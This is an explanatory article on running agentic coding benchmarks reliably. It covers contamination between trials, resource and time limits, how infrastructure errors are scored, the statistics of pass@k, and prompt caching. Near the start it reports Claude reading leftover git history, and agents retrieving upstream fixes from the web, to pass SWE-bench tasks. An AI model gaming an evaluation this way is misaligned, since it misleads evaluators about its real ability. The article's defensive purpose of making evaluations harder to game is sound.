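Coding tasks usually come with a git repository, which stores earlier versions of the project. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the git history left by previous runs. Starting each run from a fresh copy of the repository prevents this leak between runs. Anthropic does not report how many tasks the leak affected or how much it raised scores.

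The better-known leak in SWE-bench has a different cause. Every trial started from an identical state, but the repositories included the developers' later fixes, so resetting more often would not have helped. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same fault in another benchmark, Multi-SWE. Epoch AI deals with it by deleting all history after the date of the bug report and blocking the network.

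To measure such leaks, Jain, who works for the coding-tool company Cursor, had a model review 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro with the pass/fail results hidden. The model judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the git history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful trials.

Jain then reran the benchmark with tighter controls. The new harness replaced each repository's history with a single commit before the agent started, restored the full history for grading, and blocked all network traffic except downloads from approved package registries.

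| Model and benchmark | Original harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro dropped 14 points, much less than the share of trials in which it retrieved the fix. If 63% of its successes relied on retrieval, those successes contributed about 55 points to the score, so the model must have solved most of the same tasks when it could no longer look up the fixes. The leak still changed the ranking on the multilingual benchmark, where Opus 4.6 went from about three points behind Composer to more than four ahead.

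The experiment changed both controls at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of git history from that of the web, though the audit suggests that the web mattered more. The strict harness also blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, which would account for some of the loss. Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, so the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate the effect.

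#### Memory, accounts and live websites

Some agents save notes for later sessions, often in a home folder outside the task's own directory. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents with memory, gives each agent a read-only copy of that folder. An audit had found that agents could read files outside their task, and that the model grading their memories could run from a directory with access to hidden tests and reference solutions. After fixing both problems, the researchers planted a "canary" file that neither the agent nor the grading model should be able to open, and confirmed that both still worked but could not read it. A team can copy this test in an afternoon. It checks only file access, and DreamBench-SWE's containers remained connected to the network.

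Containers running at the same time can also communicate through a network. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* describes a probe that started a small service in one environment and read it from another, although the two had no folder in common. This shows that a route existed, but not that agents in ordinary evaluations use it. The same caution applies to WebArena's shared accounts.

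Agents tested on a live website share an environment that evaluators cannot reset. An agent that posts a review or fills in a form changes what later agents see, and even a search can leave a trace if the site publishes pages for popular queries. Researchers don't yet know how often such traces help a later agent, but they have studied leaks of benchmark material onto the web more closely. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) tracked research agents as they came across leaked material. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, accuracy rose from 8% to 48% after an agent found an explicit answer, though this happened only 25 times. In about 3,000 cases where the agent found only a description of the benchmark, accuracy changed little (7.1% before and 6.2% after), so further searching alone probably does not explain the increase.

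#### Rate limits and bandwidth

Model providers limit how many requests an account may send per minute, and parallel trials share that limit. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), models ran companies in a simulated supply chain, and three of them ran in parallel. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek failed, as did 8 calls to a model called Luna. The simulation recorded each failed call as an order of zero and a broken rule. Without a separate count of failed calls, these failures would have looked like bad management by the models.

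Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests a minute and stopped once the software stayed within it. In the second round, seven of DeepSeek's calls each used all 12,000 permitted output tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no text, which is arguably the model's own failure. The same error message can therefore have an external cause for one model and an internal cause for another.

Slower responses can make an agent run out of time even when no call fails. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that retries and slow model servers used up the time Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows for solving a task. Parallel trials also shared the machine's internet connection, which slowed software downloads and left less time for work. Harbor runs four trials at once by default. Inspect's "working time" limit partly fixes the problem by excluding known waits, such as those for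 rate limits. AISI notes that this can undercount working time, because it also excludes any work done during a wait.

Anthropic points out that trials that fail because of one shared fault are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Trials may also share a provider's prompt cache, which affects their cost and speed.

### The resource experiment

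Trials also compete for memory, and a container's two memory settings can change a score by more than the gap between leading models. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the machine reserves for the container, and the kill limit is the amount at which the machine terminates it. If both are 4 GB, an agent that normally uses 3 GB is terminated as soon as a compiler pushes its memory use above 4 GB. Raising only the kill limit to 12 GB lets the agent keep running through the spike, as long as the machine has memory to spare.

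Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, began with a mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the company's computing cluster. The cluster guaranteed each task its specified resources and killed any task that exceeded them, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated brief overruns.

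Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks each time. Infrastructure errors fell at every step. Three of the settings tell most of the story:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
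| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Each p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the resources had no effect. Up to 3x, the extra memory mainly stopped crashes. This added few successes, because most of the affected agents were not on their way to a correct solution. The data are compatible with a gain of a point or two, so a p-value of 0.40 does not prove that the score stayed the same. Anthropic reports that scores across this range varied by just under two points.

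Beyond 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every trial saved from a crash had passed, more than half of that rise must have come from trials that would have finished anyway. With more resources, agents could use methods that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

This favours some models in a task that asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in tools, which needs far less memory. The benchmark therefore rewards using little memory when limits are tight and making good use of a large machine when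 they are generous. Either may be worth measuring, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects without knowing the resource settings.

Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 samples each. Scores rose steadily with more memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline than at the baseline itself. These tasks need less memory, so a smaller effect makes sense. Anthropic gives no significance test for this difference. It found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

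It recommends specifying the guarantee and the kill limit separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met that test and removed nearly two-thirds of the errors. The rule works less well for small evaluations, because with few trials almost any difference is within the noise. A team with 20 tasks would do better to look at which trials crashed and raise the limit until crashes are rare.

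Anthropic also suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below three points until the resource settings are known to match. Its staff have noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly at busy times, but they have not measured this.

### Time limits and Terminal-Bench 4.0

Time limits can matter more than memory. In a separate test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* removed the limits on memory and agent time together, and scores rose by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that agents solved reliably once they had enough time, such as training a small text classifier.

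A time limit can also make one agent harness look worse than another. Buchanan and colleagues moved the same OpenAI model from the company's Codex harness to Terminus 2, and its accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the drop mostly reflected the slower harness running out of time rather than a difference in ability.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 applied Anthropic's method to the whole benchmark. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration. The maintainers first gave the tasks far more time, processing power and memory than they should need, then chose lower, practical settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour agent time limit. The maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, and the strongest models now rarely or never hit the time limit.

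Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded either the time limit or the cap on its output. For a model like this, the eight-hour limit is still part of what the test measures. The generous limit also means that an agent stuck in a loop can now occupy a machine for eight hours.

The maintainers removed eight tasks and repaired 19 in the same release, so comparing a model's scores on 3.0 and 4.0 does not isolate the effect of the new limits.

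Two teams running the same benchmark can still give their agents quite different amounts of time and memory, because their software may apply the limits in the task files differently. A Harbor task sets one number for memory, and Harbor's *Managing Resources* lists several ways to apply it: as a reservation, as a ceiling, as both, or not at all. The "guarantee" policy uses the number as both, the arrangement that caused Anthropic's crashes. The default leaves the choice to the company that hosts the containers. Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, the manual for running Harbor tasks through Inspect, states that Inspect ignores the agent time limit in the task file. Prime Intellect's own software for these tasks lets users multiply the time and resource limits.

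### What to do with infrastructure errors

Some trials will fail for technical reasons even when the setup is careful. Buchanan and colleagues found that infrastructure failures, such as crashed environments and refused logins, made up about 27% of their initial set of Terminal-Bench trials. The evaluator can count such trials as failures, leave them out, or run them again, and the right choice depends on the circumstances.

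Suppose a team runs 100 trials, of which 54 pass, 36 fail and 10 crash. The agent passes 60% of the trials that finish. The fair score depends on why the other ten crashed:

| Cause of the ten crashes | Fair score | Count as failures | Exclude | Retry until finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random machine faults | 60% | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Faults that strike hard tasks, where the agent would pass one in ten | 55% | 54% | 60% | 55% |
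| The agent's own mistakes, such as filling the disk | 54% | 54% | 60% | 60% |

Excluding crashed runs gives an accurate score only if crashes happen at random. Memory errors cluster on demanding tasks, so excluding them makes the benchmark easier. Retrying crashed runs keeps the mix of tasks intact and works well for faults outside the agent's control. But when the agent causes the crash, a retry gives it a second chance that it would not get after an ordinary mistake.

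AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if a bug in an agent appears only with certain inputs, retries will give those inputs more attempts than the rest and may inflate their success rate. AISI recommends checking afterwards whether retried trials have noticeably different results from the others. Retries can also do damage inside a trial. By default, Inspect allows a command that has timed out to run again. This is harmless if the command lists files, but repeating a payment command could pay a customer twice. A team can switch this off for commands that are unsafe to repeat.

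*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing servers and networks, retries a trial only if the environment fails during setup. Once the agent starts work, everything counts, including a crash, and an environment too damaged to grade scores zero. An agent therefore cannot earn another attempt by breaking its own network connection. The rule is simple and hard to exploit, but it also penalises the agent if the model provider has an outage halfway through a trial. *TraceBench* (2026) restarts the trial in that case. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) decides in advance that a provider stall of more than 90 seconds is an infrastructure fault, whereas a crash of the support agent is the agent's fault. Writing such definitions before seeing the scores removes the temptation to excuse a favoured system's failures.

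Timeouts are best treated as results. *AgentLeak* (2026), a privacy benchmark, excludes timed-out runs from its calculations, which is risky if agents that take longer also behave differently. In the Terminal-Bench data, the weakest agents timed out more often than they gave wrong answers, so excluding timeouts would have inflated their scores most. It would also have discarded real successes. Buchanan and colleagues report that 11.8% of the timed-out trials passed when the grader examined the state the agent had left.

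Harnesses differ in how they handle errors by default. Harbor does not retry anything unless asked, and even then it never retries agent timeouts, safety refusals or failed logins. Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error. If the user allows some errors, Inspect leaves those trials unscored, which amounts to excluding them. Another setting makes it grade whatever the agent had done before the error. By default, Inspect does not treat a model's refusal as an error, so the trial continues to grading. That seems right for an evaluation of usefulness, because a customer does not get a refund if the model refuses the request.

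Whichever rule a team chooses, it can publish the number of errors for each agent, along with the lowest possible score, which counts every error as a failure, and the highest, which counts every error as a success. In the example, these scores are 54% and 64%. If 27% of trials are missing, as in Buchanan and colleagues' data, the two scores are 27 points apart, and the result depends heavily on how the missing trials would have turned out. When one agent has many more errors than another, finding the cause is more useful than any adjustment to the scores.

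### When a clean start is unrealistic

Anthropic wants the agent in an evaluation to work roughly as it does in production, which can conflict with starting every trial from a clean state. A support agent that remembers its customers may know that someone reporting a broken kettle complained about a cracked lid last month. If every trial begins with an empty memory, the evaluation tests only how the agent handles customers it has no record of.

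One solution is to make the memory part of the starting state. The harness loads the same notes about the cracked lid before every trial and deletes them afterwards. This keeps trials comparable, but a test designer's notes are likely to be tidier than an agent's own, and the trials won't show whether an agent records the wrong thing.

An evaluation can instead test memory by putting several sessions inside one trial. The customer complains about the lid in the first session and the kettle in the second, the agent keeps the notes it saved, and the harness wipes everything before the next trial. Harbor's *Overview* recommends its multi-step tasks for testing memory this way. By default, Harbor starts a new agent session at each step, which suits a test of saved notes because the agent has only what it saved. Resuming the old session would make the test easier by giving the agent the full conversation.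 The sessions in a sequence depend on each other, so the whole sequence is one trial, however many grades it produces.

Outside services call for a similar compromise. A simulated payment system is easy to reset and cannot move real money, but it may accept a request that the real one would reject. An agent could then pass the evaluation and still fail with real customers. *AgentS4D* (2026), which tests the safety of office agents, uses controlled copies of the web pages, email and code repositories in its tasks. These copies log every request, although the containers can still reach the internet. For the refund agent, the shop could use a simulation for most trials and run a few against the payment company's own test system to find where the two behave differently.

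The choice is hardest for agents that search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends that all agents in a comparison search the same stored collection of pages, so that they differ only in the model or its way of reasoning. This makes the comparison fair but cannot show how an agent handles a page that has moved or a site that blocks it. Jain also accepts that some evaluations should leave the internet open, because using it well is part of the skill being tested. A team that tests on live sites should alternate between the agents over the same hours and days. Otherwise, if a site changes on Tuesday, the effect will look like a difference between the agent that ran on Monday and the one that ran on Wednesday.

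## How many tasks and repeated trials are needed

An agent that attempts the same task twice, from the same clean state and under the same limits, may pass once and fail once. The model's output is partly random, and an early difference can lead to a different search, file and result. A score therefore depends on chance both in which tasks the team wrote and in how the agent's attempts went. Adding tasks reduces both sources of error, but running more trials of each task reduces only the second.

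### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

pass@1 is the chance that one trial succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all *k* do. pass@k suits a programmer who can try several patches and recognise the one that works. A shop cares more about pass^k, because it wants every customer with a broken kettle to get a refund.

Suppose *c* of an agent's *m* trials at a task succeeded. The standard estimates for that task are

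pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. If the agent pays the kettle refund in three of four trials, there are four ways to pick three trials. One of them contains only successes, so pass^3 is 25%. All of them contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%. The evaluator works this out for each task and then averages over the tasks.

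Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed pass rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, pass^3 is 12.5%. On average, cubing the pass rate from four trials gives 22%, while the formula above gives 12.5%.

Averaging success rates over tasks before taking the power causes a bigger error, in the opposite direction. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). That is correct only if every task has a 75% success rate. In a suite of two tasks with success rates of 100% and 50%, the average is still 75%, but pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, or 56%. Anthropic also describes pass^k as falling to 0% by *k* = 10, but in this suite it never drops below 50%. The same shortcut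 overstates pass@3, giving 98% instead of 94%.

The gap is much larger on real benchmarks, where agents almost always pass some tasks and almost never pass others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured all three quantities for the coding model DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result for GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks.

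| Agent | pass@1 | Metric | Measured | From pass@1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | pass@5 | 52.9% | 88% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | pass^5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | pass^8 | 25% | 2% |

Five attempts leave more tasks unsolved, and five successes in a row are more common, than the 34.4% alone might suggest. A team that wants pass@k or pass^k therefore has to run each task at least *k* times.

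The choice of metric can also change the result of a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks before and after extra training. Its pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do. That would matter much more to a shop that needs the first attempt to succeed than to a programmer who can make twenty.

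### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm published the largest direct measurement in February 2026. They combined three open-weight models with two agent harnesses and two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word). They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 60,000 trials in total.

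Within each configuration, the best of the ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent differ by more than two points about a third of the time, so a two-point gain from one run of each version is weak evidence of an improvement.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in any configuration and increased it in some. In theory it should make a model repeat itself exactly, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still change the output slightly. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The model went on to run different searches, and only the second run fixed the bug.

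A lower temperature can also change what the evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview's score in one harness dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a theoretical reason not to change the temperature. An agent that passes a task 60% of the time may, at temperature zero, always pass it or always fail it. Variation between trials then becomes variation between tasks, which repeating trials can't reduce.

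Variation matters even more to a team that tests an agent on a single job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical variation between runs of one pairing was larger than the whole spread between the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, still gave a better program, so a few attempts can be enough to get a good result even when they are too few to show which agent is better.

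### Splitting the error between tasks and trials

Suppose a suite has *n* tasks with *m* trials each. Let σ_b² be the variance between tasks, which measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from one task to the next. Let σ_w² be the average variance within a task, which measures how much repeated trials differ. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do, the variance of the average score is

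σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nm*)

and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

With one trial per task, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for an agent that passes 60% of the time. An even split, 0.12 each, is a reasonable starting assumption. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that many benchmarks fit a model of task difficulty that implies this split. The results for DeepSWE-preview also imply a nearly even split, about 0.11 each.

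On that assumption, a team that can afford 200 trials gets very different precision depending on how it spends them:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 4 | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 8.1 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | 4.9 points |

Running 200 tasks once is more informative than repeating 50 tasks any number of times. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) also conclude that, for any fixed number of trials, an evaluation should use every available task before repeating any.

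The split varies between agents and benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of research and tool-use questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found that the share of variance between tasks, called the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. A high value means repeats add little. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent never solved 83 of 128 tasks in eight runs and always solved 10. Results differed between runs only on the other 35, and variation within tasks made up about a third of the total.

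All of this assumes that the team wants to know how the agent would do on similar tasks outside the suite. Regression suites are often used to check whether the agent still passes these particular tasks. In that case, the first term of the formula disappears, and repeats are as good as new tasks. Repeats are also necessary, because an agent whose success rate on the plain $60 refund has dropped from nearly 100% to 80% will still pass five trials in a row 33% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 14 trials.

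### Are 20 to 50 tasks enough?

The case for starting with 20 to 50 tasks rests on early changes having large effects. Anthropic gives no figures for those effects, but a power calculation shows how large they would have to be. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference. If two agents each run once on separate samples of *n* tasks, that is

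2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a pass rate of 60%, the smallest difference between two agents that a team could expect to confirm is about 27 points with 50 tasks and 43 points with 20. These figures assume that both agents have the variance of a 60% agent. A much better agent varies less, so the thresholds for an improvement are nearer 24 and 34 points. With 20 tasks, a team could therefore expect to confirm an improvement from 60% to about 94%, but not one from 60% to 80%.

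Early changes can be that large, for example when a developer repairs a broken refund tool, but most later changes are smaller. Anthropic adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder suites. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference between models requires 969 questions.

Statistical significance is a demanding standard for a team that has to ship one version or the other. If the new version is truly ten points better, it will still score lower about 12% of the time with 50 tasks and 20% of the time with 20. Picking the higher score is therefore usually right, though a team that makes many such choices will regularly keep harmful changes. A small suite is also useful for finding bugs, since one transcript can reveal a broken tool. Anthropic's advice is a sound way to begin, but a five-point change on such a small suite is not good evidence that either version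 is better.

### Running both agents on the same tasks

The calculation above wastes information by assuming that the two agents attempt different tasks. If both attempt the same 50, a hard task lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference.

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tasks and agent B passes 36. If the scores are treated as independent samples, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.2). If B passed every task that A passed and six more, the evidence for a difference is much stronger (p = 0.03). If B instead passed 15 tasks that A failed and failed 9 that A passed, the evidence is weak again (p = 0.31). The last two p-values come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which the agents agree and tests whether the rest split more unevenly than expected from a 50/50 chance. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test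 for comparing agents with one trial per task. With several trials per task, the evaluator can subtract A's pass rate from B's on each task and compute the standard error of those differences.

Miller gives the variance of the paired difference as

(ω² + 2σ_w²/*m*)/*n*

when both agents have the same within-task variance. Here ω² is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the agents' true success rates. It is small when the agents find the same tasks hard. Wang compared thousands of pairs of models and found a convenient rule of thumb: with one trial per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. This reduces the 27 points for 50 tasks to about 19.

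Extra trials help more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes most of the variation between tasks. The next table again assumes a 60% pass rate and an even split of the variance. It also assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two agents' success rates on each task, which makes it slightly more cautious than Wang's rule.

| Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | 200 tasks |
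|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one trial | 43 points | 27 points | 14 points |
| Same tasks, one trial | 34 points | 21 points | 11 points |
| Same tasks, five trials | 19 points | 12 points | 6 points |

If the correlation were only 0.5, the smallest detectable difference with 50 tasks would rise from 12 points to 16. The approximation is also rough with 20 tasks. Even so, pairing requires no extra runs, and with five trials it more than halves the smallest difference that a small suite can detect. Wang reports a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The smallest significant difference (a looser standard than 80% power) was 11 points without pairing, 8 with it, and 2 to 4 when the evaluator also averaged many answers to each problem.

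Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH calculate that about 9 runs of each agent are enough to detect a two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 runs are enough to detect a one-point difference. Their calculation covers only variation between runs, so it applies to comparing agents on those 500 tasks. To conclude that one agent is better at fixing bugs in general, the evaluator must also allow for the choice of tasks. If ω² is 0.048, as the table assumes, the same formula implies that no number of runs on 500 tasks would reliably detect a difference in general ability below about 2.7 points.

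### Choosing the number of trials

The rule of using new tasks before repeats assumes that tasks cost nothing to create. In practice, somebody has to write the task, its reference solution and its grader. Suppose this costs *T* per task and each trial costs *R*. A budget *B* then pays for *n* = *B*/(*T* + *mR*) tasks, and putting that into the variance formula gives

(σ_b² + σ_w²/*m*)(*T* + *mR*)/*B*

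Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on *m*. One, σ_b²*Rm*, grows with the number of trials, because money spent on repeats is not available for new tasks. The other, σ_w²*T*/*m*, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*m* = √( (*T*/*R*) × (σ_w²/σ_b²) )

If a task costs $100 to write, a trial costs $4 and the two variances are equal, the best number of trials per task is five. A budget of $10,000 then buys 83 tasks and gives a standard error of 4.2 points. One trial per task would allow 96 tasks but raise the error to 5.0 points, while 20 trials would allow only 55 tasks and give an error of 4.8 points. Any number from three to eight trials gives an error of about 4.2 points, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

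For a paired comparison, ω² replaces σ_b² in the formula. With the values in the table above, this raises the best number of trials from five to eight. Reusing a suite for many releases lowers the best number, because the cost of writing the tasks is spread across those releases. On a public benchmark, where *T* is zero, it is best to run one trial of every task before repeating any. The section on costs covers ways to make repeats cheaper.

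### Correlated trials and effective sample size

Fifty tasks with four trials each produce 200 results, but these are not 200 independent pieces of evidence. If the agent has already failed a task three times, a fourth failure is hardly news. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision:

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. With ρ at 0.5, the 200 trials are worth 80.

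Treating repeated trials of the same task as independent makes results look far more precise than they are. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each. Assuming all 400 trials were independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct figure was 7.3. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which has at least five trials for each of its 89 tasks, the same assumption roughly halves the width of the confidence intervals. When the tasks are treated as a sample, 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring agents show no significant difference, and the agents ranked 5th to 13th lie within five points of each other. Agents further apart are easier to distinguish, and about three-quarters of all 325 possible pairs differ significantly.

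Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published intervals because they reflect only the variation between runs. Such intervals are right for measuring how well agents do on the benchmark's 89 tasks, but too narrow for estimating how good they are at command-line work in general.

Tasks can be correlated with each other too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used public SWE-bench Verified results to test the effect of drawing 40 tasks from only two software projects. For a typical agent, those tasks gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. Precision falls much further when tasks are variants of one template. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with changed names and numbers, 100 problems from ten templates gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points, against 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals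 contained the right value only 51% of the time.

A team could easily make this mistake by turning ten refund stories into 50 tasks with different customers and amounts. The same formula applies, with stories in place of tasks and variants in place of trials. If the variants were as alike as Qiu's mathematics problems (ρ of about 0.74), the 50 tasks would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

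Trials may also share unrecorded conditions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a shared prompt template and the state of a cache as examples. Suppose the model provider's servers are busy half the time, and an agent passes 90% of trials when they are quiet and 50% when they are busy. Three trials in the same hour all pass about 43% of the time, while three trials at unrelated times all pass about 34% of the time. Spreading trials over several days better reflects what customers will experience. In *CogArena* (2026), where agents take part in psychology experiments, many trials happen within one session. The agent can see its earlier choices and tends to settle into a repeated policy, so statistical tests that assume independent trials overstate the evidence. In the extreme case, trials that replay answers from a response cache add no evidence.

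### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a good approximation only for large samples. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though the agent could still fail on other tasks or repeated trials.

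Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, worked well even on small samples. So did a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely; after *s* successes in *n* tasks, it takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution.

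The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20, and from 39% to 78% for 12 out of 20, so 20 trials give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. Miller recommends the usual interval, but for evaluations with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues' advice is better for a suite of 20 to 50 tasks.

Both of the better methods assume independent results, so they are not safe to apply directly to repeated trials. A rough remedy is to use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula. For a 60% score on 50 tasks with four trials each and ρ at 0.5, this gives an interval from 49% to 70%. Treating all 200 trials as independent gives 53% to 67%. A Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task is more exact but takes more work. Resampling whole groups of related tasks is a common alternative, but it fails when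 there are few groups. In Qiu's test with two software projects, its 95% intervals contained the right value only 53% of the time.

### When more tasks do not help

Some comparisons stay uncertain however many tasks the evaluator adds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks and calculated how reliably they rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. The model rankings were less reliable because a model that leads in one harness may trail in another, and most benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10.

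Adding tasks will help a shop find out whether its new refund agent beats the old one, because it is comparing two complete systems. If the shop is choosing a model for its next agent, it would learn more by testing each model in a second harness than by adding tasks. For ranking models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

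## How prompt caching lowers the cost of a run

Most of the input in a long agent run is text the model has already processed. Prompt caching makes that text much cheaper because the provider keeps part of the computation from one request and reuses it when a later request begins with the same tokens.

### Why an agent resends its history

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent loop resends the tool descriptions, the instructions and the whole conversation after every tool call. Some providers store the conversation so the harness can refer to it by an identifier, but the model must still process the full text as input.

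Each request is therefore longer than the last. If the fixed prompt has *S* tokens and each step adds *d*, a run of *n* steps sends

*nS* + *d*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. Doubling the number of steps doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the second.

### What the provider stores

For every token, each attention layer in the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. According to OpenAI, the model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to blend those tokens' values into its representation of the current token. The representation of "it" in "please refund it" can then include information from "kettle" earlier in the message. The model uses the earlier keys and values whenever it processes a new token, so the provider can save them instead of computing them again.

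A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Adding a tool result at the end therefore leaves all the cached keys and values valid. Changing one word in the instructions alters them for every later token, even where the text is the same, so the cache can be reused only up to the first difference.

The cache doesn't store responses, so the model still generates a new one for each request, and repeated trials remain separate samples. OpenAI notes that identical requests may produce different outputs.

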